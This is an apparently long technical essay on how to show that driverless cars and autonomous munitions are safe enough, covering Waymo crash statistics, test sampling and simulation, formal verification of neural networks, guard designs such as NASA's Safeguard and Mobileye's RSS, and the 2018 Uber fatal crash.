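Both rates count the vehicles involved, not the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Counting crashes for human drivers but vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo's taxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

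Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, when human drivers would have had 93. The gap is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. The overall reduction has changed little as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes.

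Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They read the description of each driverless-car incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people leave unreported. For Waymo's driverless operation, the answer was yes or maybe for 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

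They found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where it had just two crashes. Such comparisons depend heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Much of the gap is probably because Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to dense streets, while the other is an average for the whole urban area. Even against the benchmark of 1.27, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower in the years Teoh and colleagues studied.

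They also found that nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside. An empty car has fewer people to injure, so the injury rate falls even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that inflate an airbag have fallen by about as much as crashes that injure someone. That is a good answer for the comparison as a whole, but empty cars probably still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

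Old cars and drunk drivers make the human average easier to beat. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly corrected for old cars by comparing Waymo's cars, over 25 million driverless miles, with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

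The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. Its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so at most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

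Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs about a billion miles before anyone can judge its effect on deaths. Human drivers would be involved in about 22 fatal crashes over that distance, which is enough to recognise a fleet with half as many. Waymo's reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely but doesn't prove there will be fewer, because a fleet could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare kind of fatal failure.

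One critical study, by a group called Impact NYC, reached the opposite conclusion about the worst crashes. According to Miller (2026), who disputes it, the study found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars, but significantly more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's three serious crashes amount to one per 90 million miles. To have a lower rate, New York's drivers would have to cause serious injuries less often than the average American driver causes deaths. That is very hard to believe, although three crashes are too few to measure Waymo's rate precisely.

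*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

The record therefore shows that Waymo's taxis have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. It does not cover other companies' cars or conditions that Waymo has rarely met, such as heavy snow. It also combines many software releases, and Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big software change may bring new problems.

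### Sampling, judging and keeping the system the same

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the frequencies with which different situations occur in real use. The system must also stay the same throughout, and somebody must judge each outcome correctly.

The operational profile matters because a failure rate is an average. If a situation *s* makes up a share πₛ of real use and the system fails in it with probability *p*ₛ, the overall rate is

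Σ πₛ pₛ.

Suppose a munition makes an unintended engagement on 0.1 per cent of launches over open country and 5 per cent over villages. If 5 per cent of launches are over villages, the overall rate is about 0.35 per cent. If the front moves and the share of village launches rises to 60 per cent, the overall rate rises to about 3 per cent with the same munition. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each situation, partly because counting total mileage is impractical when disasters are rare. An army could then recalculate the overall rate when the mix of situations changes. But each situation needs its own trials, so showing a rate below 1 per cent in each of ten situations would take nearly 3,000 launches in total, all without an unintended engagement.

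Outcomes are easier to judge when two cars have collided than when no accident happened. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's plan. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have been necessary or pointless. To find out, the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other people on the road would have reacted.

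Records also need to distinguish between types of failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total, four failures, an assessor might try to be careful by assuming the worst about their types. Salako and Muhammad show that this can still produce a dangerously optimistic claim. They also note that treating successive decisions as independent is at best an approximation, since two decisions a tenth of a second apart concern almost the same scene.

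### Why a firing range is a poor sample of a war

A driverless taxi samples its own operational profile whenever it carries passengers. An army testing an autonomous munition on a range can judge the outcome easily, because it knows exactly what every vehicle is, and it can keep the software fixed for the length of the trial. But it cannot sample randomly from real use, because nobody knows in advance which villages the enemy will hide in, how many civilians will flee along the same road, or what decoys will appear. The enemy also has a reason to choose the situations the recogniser handles worst.

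Launches on a range are also rarely independent. Suppose an army makes 299 clean launches at ten sites, each with its own fixed set of vehicles. If the recogniser makes the same decision on every launch at a given site, the army has in effect run only ten trials. Ten clean trials support only a claim that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. To get closer to 299 independent trials, the army would need to change the place, the vehicles, the weather and the approach each time, which would add to the cost of the munitions.

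Combat launches come from real use, but the army often cannot find out what a munition hit. If it records unknown outcomes as successes, its failure rate will look lower than it is. It should record them as unknown and recalculate the rate as if they were all failures. With 299 launches and 30 unknown outcomes, the army could not exclude a failure rate of 10 per cent, even if every confirmed strike had been correct.

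Bootstrapping has the same weakness when applied to weapons. An army could begin in a sparsely populated area and expand after a clean first period, but to know the period was clean, it would have to establish what each munition hit. If the enemy adapts during that time, the results apply to a situation that no longer exists. The 299-launch test is still useful for rejecting a bad munition, since one that fails on a well-run range is unlikely to do better in a war. Passing the test supports a claim about the mix of situations on the range, and the army needs other evidence to extend that claim to war.

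### Simulation

A simulator can run millions of miles or thousands of attacks without hurting anyone, and it can concentrate on rare events. If a developer makes pedestrians step out in front of the simulated car 100 times more often than they really do, each collision that results counts as a hundredth of one in the final estimate. This technique, called importance sampling, saves a great deal of computing, but the developer still needs to know how often people really step out.

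Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish four kinds of trial. In a fully virtual test, the network runs on an ordinary computer with artificial input. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real onboard equipment receives artificial scenes. The other two are trials on a closed track and trials in public. Each successive kind gives testers less control over the conditions but is generally more realistic.

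They tried the first two kinds on a self-driving golf cart with a network that recognised people and vehicles. In the virtual tests, the simulator took about a minute to process 57 seconds of driving, and the delay varied between runs, so the same test did not always give the same result. They also had to limit the simulated lidar to a narrow area in front of the cart because the full version ran too slowly.

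In the physical tests, the cart sat on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel with a printed picture of a car. The network often classified the panel as a bed, probably because the picture had so much white space around it. This error was partly an artefact of the laboratory. The lidar, which was supposed to be the cart's safety monitor, failed to detect some obstacles in the camera's blind spot. A single mistaken braking command also forced the cart to stop completely before it could accelerate again. None of these three problems had appeared in the virtual tests.

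A developer can check whether a simulator is valid by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track. The developer first decides how much the results may differ, then compares the detector's output for each image, the estimated distances and the moment of braking. The detector should fail in the same situations in both. If it loses a pedestrian in low sun at 40 metres on the track but not in the simulator, even a large number of simulated miles is poor evidence of how it performs in low sun.

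Such a comparison covers only situations that the developer can stage physically. A developer can put a dummy in front of a car at dusk, but cannot stage every rare combination of people, weather and traffic. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding failures, which the developer can then try to reproduce on a track. It is weaker evidence that failures are rare. A billion simulated hours without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, but whether that limit holds on real streets depends on how well the simulator reproduces situations that nobody has measured.

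Waymo's road record cannot yet show whether its software reduces deaths, so the company has studied the question in simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of collisions when it replaced the other driver. The study is evidence that the software could prevent many deaths, but not that there would be fewer deaths overall, because replaying past human crashes leaves out any new kind of crash that the software might cause.

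A simulated attack on a rocket launcher would be harder to validate. The developer could compare simulated infrared images with real ones of a captured launcher, but would have no real images of camouflage the enemy has yet to use. The army would also have to model nearby civilians, who may move very differently in a war than in ordinary traffic. It could still use the simulator to find which types of lorry the recogniser mistakes for launchers, then borrow real ones and fly over them to check.

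## What can be proved about a neural network

Testing provides little evidence about situations unlike those tested. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Such proofs are possible for a trained network because its weights no longer change, which makes it a single formula, though a very long one. The difficulty is finding a property that is both precise enough to prove and relevant to safety.

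### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Let *x* be an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and let *C(x)* be the class the network gives it. The network is locally robust at *x*, within a distance ε, if

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

All the pixel values may change at once, but none by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step. That makes about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures, far too many to test. The property matters partly because attackers can search for small changes that alter a network's answer.

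### A proof by bounds and cases

To prove robustness, a program subtracts a rival class's score from the original class's score. If this margin *s* stays positive for every allowed input, the rival can never win. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and the margin

s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) + 0.15,

where ReLU(z) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose *x*₁ may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x*₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, which is an ε of 0.1 around the point (0.5, 0.2).

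Bound propagation works out the range of each quantity in turn, from the inputs to the output. Here *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and *x*₁ − 0.3 lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.15 = −0.05, and the upper bound is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.55. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that the margin is always positive.

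It doesn't show that the network fails either. The lower bound combines an *x*₁ of 0.4 in the first term with an *x*₁ of 0.6 in the second, and no single input can have both. Splitting the range of *x*₁ at 0.5 reduces this error:

| Case | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − 0.3 | Margin s |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.45 |

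The margin is at least 0.05 in both cases, and together they cover every allowed input, so *s* is always positive.

Programs for larger networks repeat the same steps. They calculate bounds for a case, and if the lower bound on the margin is positive, the property is proved for that case. Otherwise they search for an actual input with a negative margin, which would disprove the property. If they find none, they split the case and try again, until they have proved the property for every case or run out of time.

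The best programs also track how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the example, *x*₁ then cancels out, leaving *s* = 0.45 − *x*₂, which lies between 0.15 and 0.35 without any splitting. Tracking is harder when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. If *z* runs from −1 to 3, a program can use the straight line 0.75(*z* + 1) as an upper bound for ReLU(*z*), but at *z* = 0 the line gives 0.75 when the true value is 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Treating negative and positive *z* as separate cases removes the error, but *n* such ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases.

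Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem of verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, so a method that was fast for every network would also be fast for every 3-SAT instance. In practice, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

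### Aircraft collision avoidance

They tested their method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would need too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks trained to replace the table take up less than three megabytes in total.

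Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write down what the advice should be in particular situations, which they cannot do when the input is a camera image.

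| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017, with total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41 in 110 hours, no answer for 4 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all in 11 hours |
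| The advice is "strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved in 5 hours |
| The advice is never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Disproved in 11 hours |

The counterexample to the last property confirmed a disagreement between the network and the old table that had also appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Another property said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It was false for 35 networks, but this was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the attempted proof had exposed a fault in the requirement.

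The programs have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs answered all 186 questions about these networks within the time limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One program, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table in under three seconds for each of the 45 networks. Another, α,β-CROWN, took 0.4 seconds to disprove the property about strong turns that had gone unanswered in 2017. The exercise is now routine enough that the software company MathWorks offers it as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

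These proofs cover only the network's advice. Showing that a drone following that advice will avoid a collision also requires a model of how both aircraft move and how accurate the sensors are.

### The largest networks

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers had the AI tool Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months.

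The results for image networks varied widely:

| Network | What had to stay the same | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The class, when between one and all of the pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| A cut-down YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box that correctly identifies the object | 66 of 72 proved |
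| Traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 | The class | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |
| Vision transformers with up to 76,000 parameters | The class, within an ε of 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition. In 2023 Durand and colleagues considered such programs too slow and too limited to small networks for real aircraft, but the programs can clearly handle larger networks now. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG16, yet the winner still failed on 77 of the questions about them. Difficulty depends more on how many non-linear steps the bounds leave undecided, and a larger ε leaves more of them undecided. Katz and colleagues proved robustness around one ACAS Xu input in 6 seconds for an ε of 0.01 but needed four hours for an ε of 0.1.

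Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most of the images for which a counterexample was easy to find. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. A developer who relies on a proof therefore has to justify trusting the program that produced it. The organisers eventually aim to make every program output a proof that other software can check.

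Rounding is another source of error. Many of these programs prove results for exact arithmetic, while a car's computer rounds the result of each step. If the proved margin is tiny, rounding could reverse the answer, so the proof has to allow for that computer's arithmetic.

### The cost in accuracy

Developers can train a network to be easier to prove robust, but it then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and on which a program has proved it locally robust. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

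| Largest change to any pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Each row describes a separate network, trained for that size of change. The program stopped after 1,000 seconds, so more computing time might have certified some further images, but this limit affected only 6.6 per cent of images in the first row and 1.3 per cent in the second. A pedestrian detector with an ordinary accuracy of 57 per cent would be useless, however many of its answers came with a proof.

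### What robustness leaves out

A proof of local robustness shows that a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, but that answer may be wrong. If a detector overlooks a man in a dark coat, a proof of robustness for that picture means it will also overlook him in every nearly identical one.

Certified accuracy does not count wrong answers, but people must label each image, and each proof covers only images almost identical to a labelled one. The next image from a moving car's camera usually differs by more than that. If the edge of a dark coat moves by one pixel against a bright wall, the pixels along that edge change by much more than 2/255.

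Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that robustness around individual images is no evidence that the whole system is robust. They suggest that vision networks may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a car's safety. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, because some sensor noise consists of small, independent changes to pixels, which the proofs cover. But Durand and colleagues point out that this kind of noise does not represent changes in brightness or scale, which occur whenever a taxi leaves a tunnel or approaches a person.

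A taxi company would like to prove that the detector reports a pedestrian whenever there is one in the picture, but the proof would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody has. Anyone who had one could in principle run it in the car instead of the network.

A formula for "combatant" is even harder to write, because the image may not contain the information needed to decide. Under the law of war, the answer can depend on whether a person belongs to an armed force, is taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment, or has surrendered. A farmer carrying a rifle and a fighter without a uniform can look identical in a drone's infrared image. When they do, no function of the pixels can classify both correctly, so no proof could show that the network does.

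### Specifications that start from the scene

No formula defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so one approach is to start with a description of the scene and generate the picture from it. Let *z* be the description, which includes the position of any pedestrian, and let *g(z)* be the picture a generator produces from it. The requirement is that the detector's answer for *g(z)* matches the positions in *z*, for every *z* in a stated range.

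Researchers have done this for small systems. In one of the competition's problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates those images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Together they form a single network with only four inputs, which makes the problem resemble ACAS Xu. The competing programs had to determine whether the steering command stays close to that of a simpler model. Nine programs answered all 60 versions of this question, proving that it does in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

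The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include a woman carrying a mattress. The generator can also produce an incorrect picture. In another problem, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a given distance and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12, but a counterexample doesn't show whether the first network put the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second estimated the distance incorrectly.

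The allowed changes can also be extremely small. One set of 100 problems covers camera movements, which are much more realistic than independent changes to pixels, and the winner solved 99 of them. But the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a taxi at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a microsecond. For larger ranges, Durand and colleagues sample simulated conditions instead, which works for networks of any size but gives an estimate of the failure rate, not a proof.

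For a munition, generated scenes have the same weakness as synthetic training images. They can show a rocket launcher from every angle, but nobody can list everything else on a farm that the recogniser might mistake for a launcher.

### Concepts and guaranteed-safe designs

A specification could also use concepts that people understand. For example, it might require a recogniser to reject any vehicle with a red cross on its side. To check this rule, a program needs a way to find red crosses in pictures. In 2024 Ravi Mangal and colleagues proposed linking a network's internal values to such concepts with a vision-language model, which learns from pictures with captions. This allows rules that cannot be written in terms of pixels, but the check then relies on a second learned model to identify red crosses, and that model has errors of its own.

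The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification. For a driverless taxi, the specification could limit the probability of hitting anyone. The proof would then be about the harm itself, and its assumptions would be written down so that others could challenge them.

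Critics reply that this remains speculative, because the proof applies to real streets only as far as the world model is accurate. A model of a city street would have to include how children run, how wet tyres grip and how a low sun affects a camera. Checking it against real streets would require observations of rare events, which again raises the question of how many miles are enough. The critics are right so far about perception, because nobody has produced such a proof for a full-size pedestrian detector on public roads. Vibecheck suggests that AI will make proof software much less work to write, but faster proofs do not supply the missing world model.

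Proof is more useful for parts of the car that work with distances and speeds. Bloomfield and colleagues think that developers could, in principle, state suitable properties for a learned planner. A developer can also leave the network unproved and verify a simple guard that limits what the car does with the network's output. In both cases the proof must assume that the detector has reported every person and located each one to within a stated error.

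## Guards, fallback states and human supervisors

A guarded system has three parts. A component that nobody can fully assure, such as a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks the proposal, or the state of the whole vehicle, against a simple rule. If the vehicle is about to break the rule, a fallback takes control and does something crude but safe. Engineers can build the monitor and the fallback from conventional software and assure them by conventional methods. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. The network can then be wrong quite often without making the system unsafe, provided that the monitor triggers in time and the fallback works.

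### A fence in the air

NASA's Safeguard is a small box that keeps a drone inside a permitted area whatever its autopilot does. Many commercial drones have such a "geofence", but they run it on the same computer and sensors as the autopilot, so a single fault can disable both. Safeguard, which Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter.

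Before the flight, the operator loads one region the drone must stay in and any number of regions it must stay out of. Each is a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. Safeguard then calculates three boundaries. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies a distance ε inside it, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after losing power to its motors. The warning boundary lies farther in, at a distance ρε from the hard boundary, where ρ is a number above 1 that the operator chooses.

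A drone flying at 15 metres a second, 100 metres up, would take about 4.5 seconds to fall and travel 68 metres horizontally on the way down, ignoring wind and air resistance. With a ρ of 1.5, Safeguard warns the autopilot or pilot 102 metres from the hard boundary, which leaves just over two seconds to turn the drone away. If the drone comes within 68 metres of the boundary, Safeguard cuts the power.

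The right fallback for an aircraft depends on what is below it. Cutting the power is acceptable over an empty field, but near people the operator might add a parachute.

The design works because its rule uses only positions and altitudes, which the guard measures itself, so it doesn't have to recognise objects. It can still fail if somebody loads the wrong polygon or if buildings reflect the satellite signals. Dill and colleagues therefore handle the map data under the standards for airliners' navigation databases. NASA has since tested a broader system on small drones. This system also estimates risk in flight and, according to Ancel (2024), runs independently of the unassured autopilot.

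### The coverage rule in ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a general practice for aircraft, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds an input manager, which checks data from unassured sources before the monitor uses them.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the guard needs the same assurance level that the network would have needed without it. If a wrong output could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the highest level. The total assurance work falls only because these parts are much smaller than the network.

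The other principle is coverage, which means that for every condition in which the network may operate, the developer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to succeed, and must not switch control back and forth when the aircraft stays near the threshold.

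ASTM intends the practice to let a developer who meets these conditions upgrade the unassured component with few changes to the approval. Otherwise, the developer would have to produce much of the evidence again after retraining a network. One worked example is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a conventional fallback and then a human pilot as backup.

### A distance rule for cars

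The best-known rule of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye. Mobileye's *RSS explained* compares it with the advice to new drivers to stay two or three seconds behind the car in front. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

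or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car in front and *t* the response time. The strongest possible acceleration during the response is *a*, the weakest braking the car behind can count on is *b*, and the hardest braking the car in front can manage is *B*. Whenever the gap is shorter than *d*, the car must brake until it is long enough again.

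If both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 23 metres. Researchers have formally proved, for several models of traffic, that cars never collide if they all follow the rule.

The proof holds only if the numbers it assumes are correct. If the car behind might be on ice and can count on braking at only 1 metre per second squared, while the car in front is on dry road, the required gap grows to 106 metres, which other drivers would keep filling. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that allowing for the worst case can make a car drive much more cautiously, and that in some situations the rule cannot guarantee safety.

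Safeguard measures its own position, but the distance rule needs another road user's position and speed. The rule therefore also depends on the more basic step of a person or system detecting that road user.

### Trusting the network or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the network as little as possible, which they call the "dependability perspective". They call the attempt to assure the network itself the "trustworthiness perspective". They regard the two as ends of a spectrum, and a project can take partial credit for a well-made network.

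The argument for guarding is that it can support a strong claim about the whole system while assuming little about the network. Engineers have long guarded bought-in software of unknown quality for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that work on trustworthy networks often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm could occur and how much confidence is needed.

The argument for assuring the network starts from the premise that conventional guards are crude. A simple emergency brake detects a hazard late and stops the car violently, where better perception could have slowed it gently several seconds earlier. It also addresses only some kinds of crash. One American analysis of 5.9 million crashes identified 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did not help against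 side-on collisions at junctions.

Supporters of guards can reply that a small set of them might be enough, because crashes have many causes but only a few last-second remedies, essentially braking and swerving. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this reply, but it depends on showing that the guards will always choose the right remedy without constant false alarms.

One suggestion is to borrow a compromise from nuclear power. A reactor has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift, and a highly assured shutdown system. The limitation system doesn't need strong assurance, because it is there to make expensive shutdowns rare. In a driverless taxi, the main network might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop hard. A second learned system, designed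 for caution, could act as the limitation system and change lanes before the emergency brake was triggered.

The case for guarding the geofenced drone is very strong. A taxi in town needs both approaches, though neither is yet sufficient. Operators can sometimes avoid the choice by changing the job, for instance by running a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track.

### Why perception defeats the guard

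A guard that applies the distance rule to the main system's perception data cannot protect a person the main system has failed to detect. Even if the guard's code is perfectly verified, it will treat the planned path as clear and let the car proceed.

The developer can give the guard its own sensors and conventional software that reacts to any solid object. Such a guard is the taxi's nearest equivalent to Safeguard, but like any obstacle detector it cannot predict that a child will run out from the pavement. It is also more complicated than it sounds. When Bloomfield and colleagues checked the lidar logs from their golf cart's safety monitor, they found that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did.

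Alternatively, the guard can use a second neural network, which may recognise the child but needs assurance for the same reasons as the first.

### The Uber crash, second by second

The car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had a perception system, an emergency response and a human supervisor. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what each did.

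| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
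| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had her in view throughout, but each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary because that label had no expected direction of travel. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, but she was walking across it. The designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

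A cruder guard that ignored the labels and tracked the object without classifying it might have done better. By the time the car recognised an emergency, the guard would have had about four seconds of lidar positions showing something moving steadily towards the car's lane.

To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it didn't alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Braking at the software's own limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 miles an hour, if the brakes had responded instantly.

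The Volvo also had a separate guard, a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brake controller could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, so the true number of collisions avoided could be lower, but the system would probably have saved her life.

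Uber relied on the operator instead. She had travelled the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. In a police re-enactment at the site, a driver who was watching for a pedestrian could see one from 637 feet away, so an attentive operator would have had time to brake.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when it cannot avoid a collision.

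### Two channels that each fail once in 10,000

If no single perception system is good enough, a developer can install two different ones and let either of them stop the taxi. Suppose each misses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000. The chance that both miss is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, the taxi misses one pedestrian in 100 million. If 1 per cent of the first channel's misses coincide with misses by the second, the taxi misses one in a million, which is a hundred times as many.

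Two channels that share no software can still fail together, because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 is very difficult, with a dark coat, rain and glare, and each channel misses 10 per cent of the pedestrians in these encounters and none in the others. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. Even if their misses within the difficult encounters are independent, both channels will miss one pedestrian in 100,000, a thousand times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

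Bloomfield and Rushby describe a real case that would probably have been hard for any system. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi then dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included pedestrians being thrown under the wheels. Developers seem to keep finding new rare cases like this, however many they collect.

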